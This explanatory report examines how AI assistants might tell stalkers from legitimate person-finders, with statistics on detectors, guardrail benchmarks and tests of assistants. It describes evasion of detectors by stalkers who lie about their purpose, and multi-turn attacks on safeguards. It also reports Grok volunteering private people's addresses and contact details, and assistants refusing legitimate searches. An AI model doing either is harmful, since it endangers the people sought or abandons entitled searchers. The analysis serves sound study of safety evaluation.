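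The false-positive rate also depends on when the detector checks. Corll's score takes the score of the most suspicious message and adds as much as 0.45, depending on the share of messages that match a suspicious phrase. The filter blocks a request at 0.7. If a user opens with two role-play messages that each score 0.5, and both match, the total is 0.95 and the filter blocks the second message. If eighteen harmless messages followed before the filter checked, only a tenth of the messages would match, and the total would be 0.545, which passes. So a false-positive rate measured at the end of each conversation may not hold for a detector that intervenes during it. Axelsson faced a similar problem in deciding how many log records should count as one event, and he left it for later research.

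### What low precision does not prove

A precision of 7% means that 93% of alarms are false, not that the detector flags 93% of legitimate requesters. In the opening example, it flags about 1,200 of 99,900 legitimate requesters, so each has almost a 99% chance of not being flagged. The 93% and the 99% are both correct, so people can attack or defend the detector by choosing which one to quote.

An alarm with low precision can still be a sensible reason to look more closely. In that example, the chance that a conversation involves stalking is 0.1% if it is picked at random, 7% if it is flagged, and about 1 in 11,000 if it is not flagged. If a reviewer then kept 80% of the flagged stalkers and cleared 90% of the flagged innocent people, about 73 stalkers and 120 innocent requesters would remain, raising precision to 38%. The reviewer would also have cleared 18 stalkers. These figures assume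 that the reviewer makes different mistakes from the detector, which is optimistic when both read the same text.

Whether to act on an alarm depends on the action and on how the harm from missing a stalker compares with the harm from a false accusation. Doctors order a second test for many patients who turn out to be healthy, because the test does them little harm and a missed disease may kill them. But they wouldn't operate on everyone with a positive first result. Similarly, asking 1,200 innocent people one polite question may be acceptable if it stops some of the 91 stalkers, but closing 1,200 innocent people's accounts would be much harder to justify, even though the precision is 7% in both cases.

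## Which signs in a conversation tell stalkers from other searchers?

A sign helps to identify stalkers only if they give it more often than legitimate requesters do. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requesters is a stalker, and 80% of stalkers ask for an address, but so do 60% of legitimate requesters. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so asking for an address raises the chance that a requester is a stalker only from 0.1% to 0.13%. Suppose also that 20% of stalkers mention that the person they are looking for has told them to stop, compared with 0.1% of legitimate requesters. That likelihood ratio is 200, which raises the chance from 0.1% to about 17%, although 80% of stalkers don't give this sign.

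These percentages are hypothetical, and studies of stalkers usually provide only one of the two needed for such a ratio. In *Who Are the Stalkers in Hong Kong?*, 71.1% of the young adults who had stalked someone said they found the victim attractive, 62.2% wanted to get back into a relationship with the victim, and 37.8% wanted to control the victim. A survey of stalkers can't show what share of legitimate requesters write "I want her back", so it can't establish whether the phrase points to stalking. The ranking of signs below is therefore a judgement about who is likely to give them, with some support from research on stalkers.

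### Signs that many legitimate requesters share

A request for an address is weak evidence of stalking because most searches eventually need one, whether to send a letter or serve court papers. Questions about relatives are also weak evidence because relatives can lead an adoptee to her mother or an heir searcher to the heirs.

An interest in a former partner may be a somewhat stronger sign. *Forecasting Stalking Recidivism Using the Guidelines for Stalking Assessment and Management (SAM)* (Coupland, Storey and colleagues, 2022) reports that, of 100 stalking offenders, 53% had stalked a relative or former partner, 30% an acquaintance and 17% a stranger. But former partners also look for each other to get divorced, collect a debt or have a protection order served. If half of stalkers and only 5% of legitimate searchers asked about a former partner, stalkers would be 10 times as likely to do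 so. Even then, if 1 in 1,000 searchers were a stalker, 99 in 100 people asking about a former partner would be legitimate.

Strong feelings are hard to use as a sign because they vary so much among stalkers. *Personality Attributions in the Context of Stalking of Ex-Intimates or Others* reviews surveys in which victims of cyberstalking thought their stalkers were acting out of affection, rejection, obsession, jealousy or revenge. Legitimate searchers can have some of the same feelings, such as an adoptee who feels rejected or a survivor who wants revenge. The same article reports that researchers' categories of stalkers overlap too much to support predictions, so a detector would gain little from matching requesters to a stalker profile.

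### Signs of a refusal, surveillance or a threat

The stronger signs are things that an ordinary search rarely requires. Each still has innocent explanations.

| Sign | Why it is stronger | Who else might give it |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying on after the other person has blocked the requester or told them to stop | The requester knows that the contact is unwelcome | A creditor or process server with lawful business |
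| A no-contact order against the requester | A court has already forbidden contact | A survivor whose abuser obtained the order |
| Tracking someone secretly or following their live location | A letter or a court case seldom needs it | A parent of a young child, or a survivor who fears that her abuser is nearby |
| Planning to surprise the person somewhere | It takes away the person's choice of whether to meet | A process server, a reporter or a friend planning a party |
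| Threatening the person | No legitimate search needs a threat | A survivor venting her anger |

A detector has to work out who did what to whom. "I have a restraining order against him" and "he has a restraining order against me" contain nearly the same words, but only the second describes an order that binds the requester. Survivors probably write about blocking, restraining orders and stalking more often than stalkers do, so a detector that reacts to those words alone could flag the people it should protect.

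A detector also has to count repeated contact with the victim rather than repeated questions to the assistant. The examples of escalation in *Perceptions of Stalking*, such as telephone calls, gifts and texts, involve increasing contact with the victim. An adoptee might ask an assistant a hundred questions before she first writes to her birth mother, and a stalker who visits a woman's workplace every day might ask only one.

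### What stalking risk assessment adds

Professionals use the Guidelines for Stalking Assessment and Management (SAM) to assess known stalkers. The guidelines list 30 risk factors, ten each about the stalking, the perpetrator and the victim's circumstances. Coupland and colleagues applied them to the files of 100 offenders from a Canadian forensic clinic, then searched police records covering a median of more than 13 years after discharge. Of the 100, 45 came to police attention for stalking again. Courts convicted six of them, another 18 faced charges, and the other 21 were only investigated.

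The researchers scored each factor from 1 to 9 and estimated how much each extra point changed the rate at which offenders stalked again.

| Factor | Change per point, first 5 years | Change per point, 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | +25% | +14% |
| Threatens the victim | +23% | +18% |
| Violates supervision while stalking | +20% | +19% |
| Stalking is persistent | +18% | +13% |
| Obsessed | +13% | +9% (not significant) |
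| Direct contact with the victim | +8% (not significant) | +1% (not significant) |
| Perpetrator is distressed | +2% (not significant) | 0% (not significant) |
| Approaches the victim | −2% (not significant) | −4% (not significant) |

If each point has the same effect, an offender with the highest score for threats would stalk again at about five times the rate of one with the lowest (1.23^8 ≈ 5.2). The results for threats, persistence and breaking official restrictions fit the ranking above. But the researchers ran 90 tests, one for each factor over each of three periods. Four or five of those would look significant by chance, and the result for obsession is among the less secure.

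These percentages can't serve as likelihood ratios because everyone in the study was already a stalker. The study shows which stalkers went on to stalk again, but a detector has to tell stalkers from other searchers, such as adoptees and creditors. Approaching the victim could be so common among stalkers that it doesn't predict which of them will continue, yet still help separate them from other searchers. Anger could help predict which stalkers will continue but be a poor way to tell stalkers from angry survivors.

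The raters also had much more information than an assistant has, typically including police reports, criminal records and interviews with victims. The victim's distress had the largest effect, at 34% per point over five years, and a requester is unlikely to report that honestly. Even with all this material, the trained raters' overall judgements of low, moderate or high risk did not significantly predict further stalking, although a total of the individual factors did. But an earlier Australian study of 131 offenders, which Coupland and colleagues review, found that such judgements did predict renewed stalking of the same victim.

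### Why the ratios cannot simply be multiplied

Under Bayes' rule, a detector can multiply the likelihood ratios of several signs only if the signs are independent among stalkers and among legitimate requesters. In person-finding they usually aren't, because one innocent reason can produce several signs. For example, an adoptee may ask for an address, ask about relatives and want secrecy, all because she is looking for her birth mother.

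In a hypothetical group of 100,000 requesters, 100 are stalkers. Of the 99,900 legitimate requesters, 10% (9,990) are tracing birth relatives. For simplicity, all of these tracers show all three signs and the other legitimate requesters show none. Among the stalkers, 60 show all three signs and 40 show none. Each sign therefore appears in 60% of stalkers and 10% of legitimate requesters, a ratio of 6.

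Everyone who gives the first sign also gives the other two, so the second and third add no information. Sixty stalkers and 9,990 tracers give all three signs, so the chance of stalking is 60 in 10,050, or 0.6%. A detector that multiplies the three ratios gets 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, which turns a base rate of 1 in 1,000 into a 17.8% chance, about thirty times too high.

The overlap would be smaller in reality, but the correct method is the same. For signs A and B, the combined ratio is:

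ratio(A and B) = ratio(A) × (share of stalkers giving A who also give B) / (share of legitimate requesters giving A who also give B)

Suppose 80% of stalkers who ask for an address also ask about relatives, and 70% of legitimate requesters who ask for an address do too. Among people who ask for an address, asking about relatives then multiplies the odds that the requester is a stalker by only 1.14, not by 6.

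A sign with a different cause can still add a lot of evidence. Suppose 12 of the 60 stalkers say the other person has told them to stop, and so do 10 of the 9,990 tracers. Among people who give all four signs, 12 of 22 are stalkers, so the chance that someone is a stalker rises from 0.6% to 55%. Looking for a birth mother explains the questions about relatives, but it doesn't explain carrying on after she has refused contact. The stronger signs can also share a cause. If a woman blocks a man, tells him to stop and gets a court order, all three may follow from the same incident, and a detector that treats them as independent will again be overconfident.

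Researchers would need many real conversations of each kind to estimate these overlaps, including enough from stalkers to count how often signs appear together. Testing each sign separately would not reveal the overlaps.

### What a stated purpose is worth

A stated purpose can lower suspicion as well as raise it. Suppose 30% of legitimate requesters say they are looking for a birth relative, and only 3% of stalkers say the same. The claim then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, so it lowers the chance of stalking from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000.

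But if stalkers learn that the claim works and 30% of them make it, the ratio becomes 1 and the claim no longer helps the detector. If 60% make it, the claim doubles the odds that the searcher is a stalker. So an explanation's value depends on how many people lie, and relying on it gives stalkers a reason to lie more. A ratio measured before a company starts using a sign may not hold afterwards.

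Some abusers already use a pretext of this kind with the police. The Minnesota Criminal Justice Collaborative on Domestic Violence's *Missing persons reports and domestic violence victims* (2017), guidance for police and advocates, describes how victims of domestic violence commonly leave for a confidential place such as a shelter, a hotel or a friend's home. The abusive partner sometimes then reports the victim missing or claims that the victim has kidnapped their child. The guidance describes this as a known practice, without giving a rate or a particular case. An abuser who would tell this story to a police officer could easily tell it to an assistant.

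The same story is often true. In *Ask Amanda My Cousin Is Missing*, an advice column on a website for survivors, a reader worries about a cousin who may be in a shelter. The columnist says she would consider filing a missing-person report if the cousin doesn't get in touch soon. So an honest relative may have a good reason to do exactly what the abusers in Minnesota do. The person may also really be missing and in danger, so refusing automatically is risky.

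A police report doesn't reliably distinguish stalkers from other searchers either, because the person who filed it may have lied to the officer. WSCADV, Washington State's coalition against domestic violence, explains that officers on missing-person cases are trying to find out whether the survivor left voluntarily or may be in danger. It advises advocates to tell officers that advocates can't disclose anything about a participant without written permission.

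How well a searcher's questions fit the stated purpose may be better evidence than the purpose itself. An adoptee who wants to write to her birth mother has no obvious need for her mother's live location, and a debt collector has no obvious need to know whether the debtor has a new boyfriend. Such a mismatch should count for more than a dramatic story or a missing explanation, though this is an inference rather than a research finding. Checking for mismatches mainly catches careless stalkers, since a patient one can ask only for what his story requires, and he may still get an address if the story calls for one.

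### False alarms on scam-like conversations

Detectors for other harms give some idea of how badly hard benign cases can affect performance. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a system that analyzes a conversation between a user and a possible scammer. It keeps a running summary and reassesses the conversation every few messages, more often as the threat appears to grow.

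The researchers wrote 76 harmless conversations that open as a scam might, such as with a text to a wrong number or a relative asking for money. They left out links and telephone numbers, so the detector could use only the course of the conversation. It flagged 5 of the 76, or 6.6% (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 14.5%). Two of the false alarms were in the ten wrong-number chats, a rate of 20%, but with so few conversations the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. The other three were in conversations about a family emergency, finance and a gift-card purchase. Conversations with recruiters, banks, marketplace sellers and customer support caused no false alarms.

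On the main set of 150 harmless conversations, the detector raised 4 false alarms, or 2.7% (interval 1.0% to 6.7%). The two intervals overlap, so these figures alone don't establish that scam-like conversations are harder. But the main set also included some scam-like conversations. It combined 135 conversations from general collections with 15 that the researchers had written to resemble scams, and in their error analysis the researchers attributed the remaining false alarms to deliberately scam-like cases. If all four came from the 15, the false-positive rate was 27% on those and zero on ordinary dialogue, a difference that the 2.7% average would hide.

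The false alarm rate in actual use could exceed the 6.6% that Adnan and colleagues call a realistic upper bound, because the interval reaches 14.5% and real conversations may differ from the ones the researchers wrote. The rate also may not apply to stalking. The harmless conversations in the stress test include a harmless outcome, whereas a person-finding conversation can end with an address and no evidence of what the requester did with it.

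Outside evidence reduced false positives in their experiments. One component of the system checks a sender's phone numbers, links and claimed company against search results. Without it, the system caught just as many scams, but its false-positive rate on the main set rose from 2.7% to 6.7%. An assistant can rarely check a requester's claims this way.

In the same work, 100 people each judged 12 conversations without the system's help. They recognised 73.5% of the scams but only 49.5% of the harmless conversations, with "not sure" counted as wrong. If people are similarly suspicious of person-finding requests, human reviewers will uphold many of a detector's false alarms.

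### Detectors that react to collecting facts about a person

The benchmark in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* tests hard benign cases more directly by pairing harmful conversations with benign "twins" of the same length and on matching topics. Its detectors did much worse on these twins than on the ordinary chats described earlier. The twin results come from the paraphrased version of the benchmark, with each detector set to catch about 90% of harmful conversations.

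| Detector | Ordinary chats flagged | Benign twins flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of three warning signals | 0% | 72.5% |
| Trained neural network | 20% | 42.5% |
| Network trained to ignore the type of threat | 0% | 17.5% |

The first detector looks perfect on ordinary chats and nearly useless on the twins.

The rates on ordinary chats can also exceed 20%. When the researchers added two more kinds of harm and again set each network to catch 90% of harmful conversations, the two networks flagged 80% and 100% of the ordinary chats. Raising the second network's threshold from 0.476 to 0.492 cut its rate from 100% to zero. The researchers recommend using ordinary chats to set thresholds, but they chose the 0.492 threshold and reported its result on the same 1,000 chats. Because the scores were so close together, a slightly different set of chats could have produced many false alarms.

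One of the three signals measures how much the conversation reveals about each person in it. It records details such as name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact information, and gives more weight to sensitive ones. The score grows faster as the profile fills up. The reference version squares the completed share, so half a profile scores 0.25 and a full one scores 1. A stalker's research would raise this score, but almost any successful search for a lost friend produces the same kind of profile.

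The benchmark includes conversations in which a user gathers individually harmless facts that together identify or target someone. In the original version, the weighted sum scored the harmful conversation higher than a benign one in only about 16% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. The matched benign conversations were about well-known historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, and the software detected more names and places in them than in the conversations about fictional targets.

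The trained network ranked these conversations almost perfectly when its training included examples of them. When the researchers trained it only on the two other kinds of harm, it ranked essentially every benign twin above every harmful conversation. In the larger benchmark, training on four other kinds raised the result only to about 42%. A detector trained on other harms may therefore fail to recognise stalking. The near-perfect result isn't reassuring either, because a question about Marie Curie is a poor substitute for a legitimate question about a living private person.

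### Arguing both readings before deciding

A model that notices one alarming detail may settle on a harmful interpretation and then look for reasons to support it. *TRACE* tries to prevent this by making the model consider two interpretations before it replies. The model first lists signs of manipulation. It then makes the strongest case for a legitimate purpose and the strongest case for a harmful one, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. It uses these to assign an overall risk score from 1 to 5, which determines whether it helps, helps cautiously or declines. The method borrows from the analysis of competing hypotheses, which intelligence analysts use to compare rival explanations.

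The trained model complied fully with 93.0% of 2,077 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects in one test and 93.6% of 250 prompts in another, compared with 93.2% and 92.8% for the original model. The average success rate of seven kinds of multi-turn attack fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. With the strongest rival defence, 31.4% of attacks succeeded, and the model complied fully with only 44.1% and 62.0% of the harmless prompts.

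Comparing two readings may not explain all of this. After the first stage of training, the model already wrote out both readings but complied with only 85.8% of the larger set. The rate rose to 93.0% after a second stage, which included harmless conversations on sensitive subjects and rewarded useful answers to them. A version for person-finding would probably also need legitimate searches in its training data.

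A stalking detector would also need different signs from TRACE's. TRACE checks for gradual narrowing, which also occurs in honest searches, and for signs such as emotional pressure and claims of authority, which a desperate adoptee or a process server who mentions her job could seem to show. A list based on known refusals of contact and covert tracking would suit stalking better.

Even with better signs, a conversation will often fit both a stalker and a legitimate searcher. If a user asks for a woman's married name and then her address, the model can make a good case for either an old school friend or a stalker. Suppose it rates the plausibility of each at 6 out of 10. If those ratings mean that the text fits both explanations equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance of stalking stays at the base rate. If the base rate is 1 in 1,000, a model that took the equal ratings to mean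 a 50% chance of stalking would overestimate the risk by a factor of 500.

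## How often do today's assistants refuse legitimate searches?

Nobody seems to have published the share of legitimate person-finding requests that AI assistants refuse. Journalists have asked assistants for real people's addresses and phone numbers, and researchers have tested related requests, such as naming someone in a photograph. The results vary widely between assistants and from month to month. But hardly any of these tests involved a requester with a known, legitimate reason to search.

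General tests of needless refusals don't measure how often assistants refuse legitimate searches for people. XSTest, an early one from 2023, has 250 safe prompts, 50 of them about privacy. Those 50 ask for public facts or for details about fictional characters, so a model can pass without handling a question about a private living person.

### What the developers' rules depend on

OpenAI's Model Spec, as described earlier, restricts personal information mainly by what the user asks for, rather than by why they want it or whether the person sought agrees. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a summary of an earlier version by the blogger thezvi, lists sensitive personal data as "restricted content", which the model shouldn't produce itself but may transform. That fits an example in the Model Spec in which the assistant pulls the phone numbers with a given area code from a user's local PTA (parent-teacher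 association) directory. On the same grounds, an adoptee who pastes in an obituary could probably get a list of the relatives it names, but not their addresses.

Another of OpenAI's rules concerns methods. When explaining an earlier version, OpenAI wrote that the model should never give detailed instructions for violating personal privacy, and listed these alongside instructions for building a bomb. The rule is harder to apply to person-finding, because the steps for tracing a birth mother through marriage records are the same whoever follows them, and whether they violate privacy depends on the purpose.

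OpenAI has revised the Model Spec at least twice since the October 2025 version, in December 2025 and August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* list new principles for teenage users, guidance on false premises and small edits, but no change to the privacy rule.

Anthropic's 2025 usage policy forbade users to collect private information, such as non-public contact details, without permission. Read strictly, this would rule out most searches for lost relatives, because people can't ask permission from someone they haven't found.

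xAI's rule depends on what the user does. According to Harrison Dupré, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, the company's terms of service prohibit using its chatbot Grok for harmful activities, including "violating a person's privacy". The model card, a document about how Grok should behave, mentions filters that reject harmful requests but doesn't list stalking or requests for personal information among them. A ban on misuse lets the company act against a user afterwards, but it doesn't tell the model which questions to decline.

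These rules are not good evidence of what an assistant does in practice. OpenAI warned in October 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

### Two journalists' tests, five months apart

In December 2025, Futurism gave the free web version of Grok the names of 33 people who weren't public figures, with prompts as short as a name and the word "address". Grok returned ten current home addresses, seven outdated ones and four work addresses. In about a dozen cases it gave addresses for other people, often a list of people with similar names. It flatly refused once. (These figures add up to 34, so at least one answer probably falls into two categories.) Without being asked, Grok also gave phone numbers, e-mail addresses and lists of relatives with their addresses. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar prompts, but Futurism doesn't report how many times it tried them.

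In a smaller test in May 2026, Novak asked five assistants for his own phone number (*ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, 2026).

| Assistant | Private people's addresses, December 2025 | Novak's phone number, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Declined | Gave a real but outdated number |
| Claude | Declined | Declined |
| Gemini | Declined | Declined, but suggested two e-mail addresses |
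| Grok | Gave a current home address for 10 of 33 people | Declined |
| Perplexity | Not reported | Declined, but gave his user name on Signal, a messaging app |

Within five months, ChatGPT and Grok switched which one refused and which one answered. This may be because one request was for a journalist's phone number and the other was for a private person's home address, although ChatGPT also gave Novak's old address when he asked for it. Both details appeared in a PDF of a records request he had made to a government agency in 2016. Under OpenAI's rule, the assistant should withhold private information even if it is somewhere online, so either ChatGPT broke the rule or it didn't classify the details as private.

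Another explanation is that the assistants had changed. In March 2026, OpenAI announced an update to ChatGPT that improved answers based on web searches and reduced "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats. Nobody has shown that this made ChatGPT more likely to give out phone numbers. But companies adjust their assistants every few months, so a refusal rate measured before an update may not hold after it.

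Novak also told Grok that he needed the number as a matter of life and death, and told Claude, as if he were someone else, that Novak had once given him the number but he had forgotten it. Both assistants still refused. They could have been following a fixed rule about phone numbers or doubting his reasons, and their answers don't show which. A fixed rule would also block a process server, but an assistant that only doubted Novak's reasons might accept a process server's.

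Results also depended on whether the search started from a name or a number. Gemini wouldn't give Novak's number to someone who had his name. But when Novak entered a number he gives out freely and asked whose it was, Gemini correctly named him, while the other assistants refused. A survivor who keeps getting calls from an unknown number might need to search by number.

Novak was asking for his own number, so he was certainly not stalking anyone, yet four of the five assistants refused him. This doesn't mean the false-refusal rate is 80%. Only Grok remarked that he was asking about himself, and many people would want assistants to keep their numbers from strangers. The same refusals might have protected Novak if someone else had asked for his number.

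### Answers about the wrong person

An article by Eileen Guo in MIT Technology Review, about people who get calls meant for someone else, prompted Novak. Gemini had been giving out the number of one of them, a software developer in Israel, and strangers called him for customer service. According to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), the article also covered research by Yael Eiger and two collaborators into how people can use chatbots to find personal information. That research was still under way in May 2026.

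A wrong answer can hurt a legitimate searcher as much as a refusal. When Novak asked ChatGPT for another number in California, it gave him the number of a different Matt Novak in Los Angeles. A man looking for his old housemate Susan Keller could write to the wrong Susan Keller, get no reply and conclude that she doesn't want to hear from him. An adoptee who writes to the wrong woman may reveal a family secret to a stranger. A study that counted only refusals would record both searches as successes.

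### Studies that score every refusal the same way

Academic studies come closer to measuring refusals, but each assumes in advance that refusing is either right or wrong. *TOOLSMITH* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assumes it is wrong and scored each refusal as an incorrect answer. It tested models on image questions, many of which required a web search. Some concerned real people, such as who appears in a photograph or where a researcher works. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 refused some of these even when the answer was a widely available fact about a public figure.

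This is probably the closest thing to a measured false refusal, but the researchers don't report how many refusals there were. They say refusals are part of the reason GPT-5 scored below smaller models on some benchmarks. With the same basic search tools, GPT-5 averaged 51.8% on three of them, compared with 55.5% for Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model. That gap of 3.7 percentage points isn't a refusal rate, and refusals about people probably don't explain all of it, because GPT-5 also trailed by 3.3 points on one of the three benchmarks that asks about things such as species and landmarks.

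Some of GPT-5's refusals may have been right. A user can photograph a woman on a train and ask who she is, and there is no way to tell whether she is a public figure without identifying her. A rule against identifying faces prevents that kind of misuse, but it also means refusing harmless questions about celebrities.

For *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that starts with a few personal details, typically a name and an affiliation, and searches the web to compile a profile. They report that the profiles were more than 90% accurate, and that each took under ten minutes and cost less than $3.

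The agent looks for three kinds of information. Some is stated outright, such as an e-mail address. Some can be inferred from context, as when a blog post about a particular kind of road junction reveals that the writer lives in Melbourne. The rest can be inferred only by combining sources. In one example, a student posts a conference acceptance e-mail with the name masked and says it is their first paper. Another post mentions good food near campus and shows the city. The agent can compare these details with the conference's public list of papers to identify the student.

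An adoptee does much the same when she combines a DNA match with an obituary. But Chen and colleagues treat the searcher as an adversary, whether the motive is harassment or recruitment, and their scenarios don't include relatives or old friends. They also propose defences for AI companies. A defence that made the model refuse every search for a person would look perfect under this assumption, because the study includes no legitimate searchers.

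### 1,600 requests to justify abuse

Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) report the largest set of refusals in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, which has not yet passed peer review. On 21 December 2025 they sent 1,600 prompts to each of six AI systems. Every prompt asked for a message justifying digital abuse, such as tracking a partner or sharing intimate images. The prompts covered 320 scenarios, each worded five ways, that differed in the relationship, the kind of abuse, the victim's past consent and how strongly she resisted.

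Four systems refused fewer than 1% of the prompts. The other two, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused most of them. These figures don't show whether the two stricter systems would also refuse harmless requests, because the set contained none. Even a system that refused every message mentioning a partner's phone would have done very well. In every scenario, the victim had never consented, had consented only in certain situations, had withdrawn her consent or had left it unclear. No scenario involved two people who had both freely agreed to share their locations.

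A second experiment bears more directly on person-finding. Lyu and colleagues wrote 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described the victim as, for instance, "my wife" or "a stranger". The two stricter systems complied 4.4 and 10.8 times as often when the label was intimate. The researchers deliberately chose many scenarios in which systems had already complied, so the results don't show how often the label matters in ordinary use.

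If the same thing happens with searches, a man looking for "my wife", who has fled from him, could meet less resistance than an adoptee looking for a woman she has never met. Nobody has tested this, and messages justifying abuse are very different from requests for an address. The intimate labels also described current partners, not former ones. The four chatbots Prakash and colleagues tested attempted every question about technology-facilitated abuse, so a sensitive subject alone doesn't always lead to a refusal.

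### Why nobody can mark a bare request for an address

Futurism's prompts contained a name and the word "address". A daughter, a bailiff or a stalker could have typed them, so no one can judge whether an answer was right for the person asking.

Suppose stalkers and legitimate requesters send an assistant the same prompt, and the assistant refuses it with probability r. It then refuses the same share r of both groups. If a refusal counts as an alarm, sensitivity and the false-positive rate both equal r. The likelihood ratio is r/r = 1, so the alarm provides no information about who is asking.

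Grok flatly refused one name in 33, or 3%. On prompts like these, its sensitivity and its false-positive rate would therefore both be about 3%. An assistant that always refuses has a sensitivity of 100% and a false-positive rate of 100%. If 1 in 1,000 people who send the prompt is a stalker, then 1 in 1,000 of the people either assistant refuses is a stalker too. Tests with bare prompts measure how freely an assistant gives out addresses, and they can't measure how well it recognises stalkers. (An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could treat two people differently, but the journalists didn't vary this.)

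Even knowing everything about the requester wouldn't always show whether a refusal was a mistake, because an assistant may be right to withhold a birth mother's address from a daughter with good intentions. A grader therefore has to judge separately whether the assistant misjudged the daughter's intentions and whether it was right to withhold the address.

### A test that could measure the error

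To count false refusals, researchers need conversations in which they know the requester's purpose. They could write these in pairs. In one, an adoptee wants to send her birth mother a first letter. In the other, the mother has already told an intermediary that she wants no contact, and the adoptee asks which entrance her mother uses at work. The two should be similar in length and share many of the same words, so that a detector can't pass by reacting to "birth mother" or "address".

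Something in the text must still distinguish the two conversations. If they are identical, an assistant can only treat both people alike, so those pairs should go into a separate result about the company's rules.

Suppose an assistant refuses only the harmful conversation in 90 of 300 pairs, only the legitimate one in 10, and both or neither in the remaining 200. Its refusal rate is then 27 percentage points higher for harmful conversations than for legitimate ones, and that difference comes entirely from the 100 pairs it treated unequally. The researchers should still report how many of the other 200 pairs ended in two refusals, since each of those includes a legitimate requester whom the assistant turned away.

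Every kind of searcher has to appear, and the average then depends on how common each kind is. The figures below are invented.

| Requester | Share of legitimate requests | Refused in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Old friends | 70% | 2% |
| Birth relatives | 15% | 10% |
| Creditors, process servers and heir searchers | 10% | 20% |
| Journalists | 4% | 25% |
| Survivors | 1% | 40% |

A test with equal numbers from each group would give a refusal rate of 19.4%. The rate is 6.3% when weighted by how often each group asks. The lower figure is the right one for predicting how many people an assistant refuses, but it doesn't show how often survivors are refused, so the test results should also include the rate for each group. Only the companies have the conversations needed to estimate each group's real share of requests.

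A random sample of conversations would probably contain too few stalkers to estimate sensitivity. Researchers can instead measure sensitivity on a separate, larger collection of harmful conversations, measure the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, and combine the two using an explicit base rate.

The scoring should also separate full help, partial help and refusal. Lyu and colleagues had a category for answers that gave a warning and then complied. Claude's compliance rate was 3.4% when they counted these answers as compliance and 0.7% when they didn't. Partial help is likely to be more common in person-finding. An assistant might draft an adoptee's letter but withhold the address, and a test with only two categories would have to count this as either a success or a failure.

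Researchers should run each test conversation with web search on and off, because an assistant without web access may not know an address, and a careless grader could mistake this for a refusal. They should ask the assistant to find volunteers who have agreed to it, which would also let them check whether an address is correct. Only the company can count false positives in which the requester gets a helpful answer but the conversation is silently sent to an account reviewer, because outsiders can see only what the assistant writes.

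### How many conversations would it take?

As explained earlier, a detector that raises no false alarm in n legitimate conversations may still have a false-positive rate of about 3/n. That limit comes from the chance of seeing no alarm, which is (1 − p)^n if the true rate is p and the conversations are independent. The chance falls to 5% when:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

A detector that raises no alarms in 300 legitimate conversations may still flag up to 1% of legitimate conversations in use, or 1,000 people in every 100,000. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations without an alarm. A single false alarm among those 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%, and the researchers would then need about 4,700 conversations in total, with no second alarm, to lower it to 0.1%.

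These numbers apply to each group of requesters separately, because 3,000 conversations with old friends would provide very little evidence about survivors. With ten groups, a limit of 0.1% for each takes 30,000 conversations.

Rewording one scenario several times doesn't add as much evidence as writing new ones. When Lyu and colleagues took prompts that had produced harmful answers and resent them in new sessions, some a week later, 96% to 100% produced harmful answers again. Rewordings may behave almost as predictably. If 3,000 conversations consist of 600 scenarios in five wordings each, and the wording never changes the result, the researchers effectively have 600 observations. Finding no false alarms would then rule out only rates above 0.5%.

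Visible refusals should be easier to measure than alarms, because they are probably much more common. If an assistant refuses about 30% of requests from adoptees, roughly 320 varied conversations are enough to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. A university group could run such a test on several assistants without the companies' help, and repeat it after each major update.

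## What does a wrong refusal or suspicion cost, and who pays?

Even an accurate refusal rate wouldn't measure the harm refusals did, because a process server might lose ten minutes while an adoptee might lose her only chance to meet her mother. The assistant may also treat legitimate requesters as suspects, or the company may act against their accounts. These harms can occur separately. For example, an assistant that refuses to give anyone a private address withholds help without accusing the user. If it instead gives the address but silently flags the conversation, the user gets help but may find her account closed a week later.

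### What each group loses without the assistant's help

The losses below are judgements based on how each group searches, and nobody has measured them.

| Requester | Other ways to search | What a refusal may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Process server or debt collector | Paid databases, public records | Time and a fee |
| Heir searcher | Certificates, public records | Time, or a client lost to a faster rival |
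| Journalist | Colleagues, sources, public records | A missed deadline, or a story without the accused person's reply |
| Old friend | Mutual friends, social media | A friendship that might have resumed |
| Adoptee | DNA tests, and registers or tracing services in some places | Contact with a parent who may die first |
| Survivor | Police, advocates, custody alerts | A delayed protection order, or not knowing that the abuser is nearby |

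Professionals usually lose the least. A process server who already pays for databases can charge the client for an extra hour. A man serving papers for his sister has no database subscription and may have to hire a professional.

How much a wrong refusal harms an adoptee depends on how long her parent has left to live. In the Irish tracing cases that closed in 2024, the people sought were 71 years old on average. If a refusal discourages an adoptee for a year, and her mother has a 3% chance of dying in that year, three in every 100 such refusals would end any chance of contact. Many of those mothers would have declined to meet anyway. Only 23% of the reachable Irish mothers had a reunion, and at that rate fewer than one refusal in 100 would prevent one. A refusal usually just delays contact, but nobody can tell in advance which refusals will rule it out permanently.

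A survivor may need to know her abuser's location within days, because a protection order may have little force until someone finds him and serves him with it. If he has moved nearby, she may run into him before she knows he is there.

A refusal meant to protect the person sought can also harm them. A tenant whom the process server can't find may learn of an eviction case only after losing it, and an heir may never hear of an inheritance. Some birth mothers have hoped for decades for a letter from their child.

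### Do refused searchers go elsewhere?

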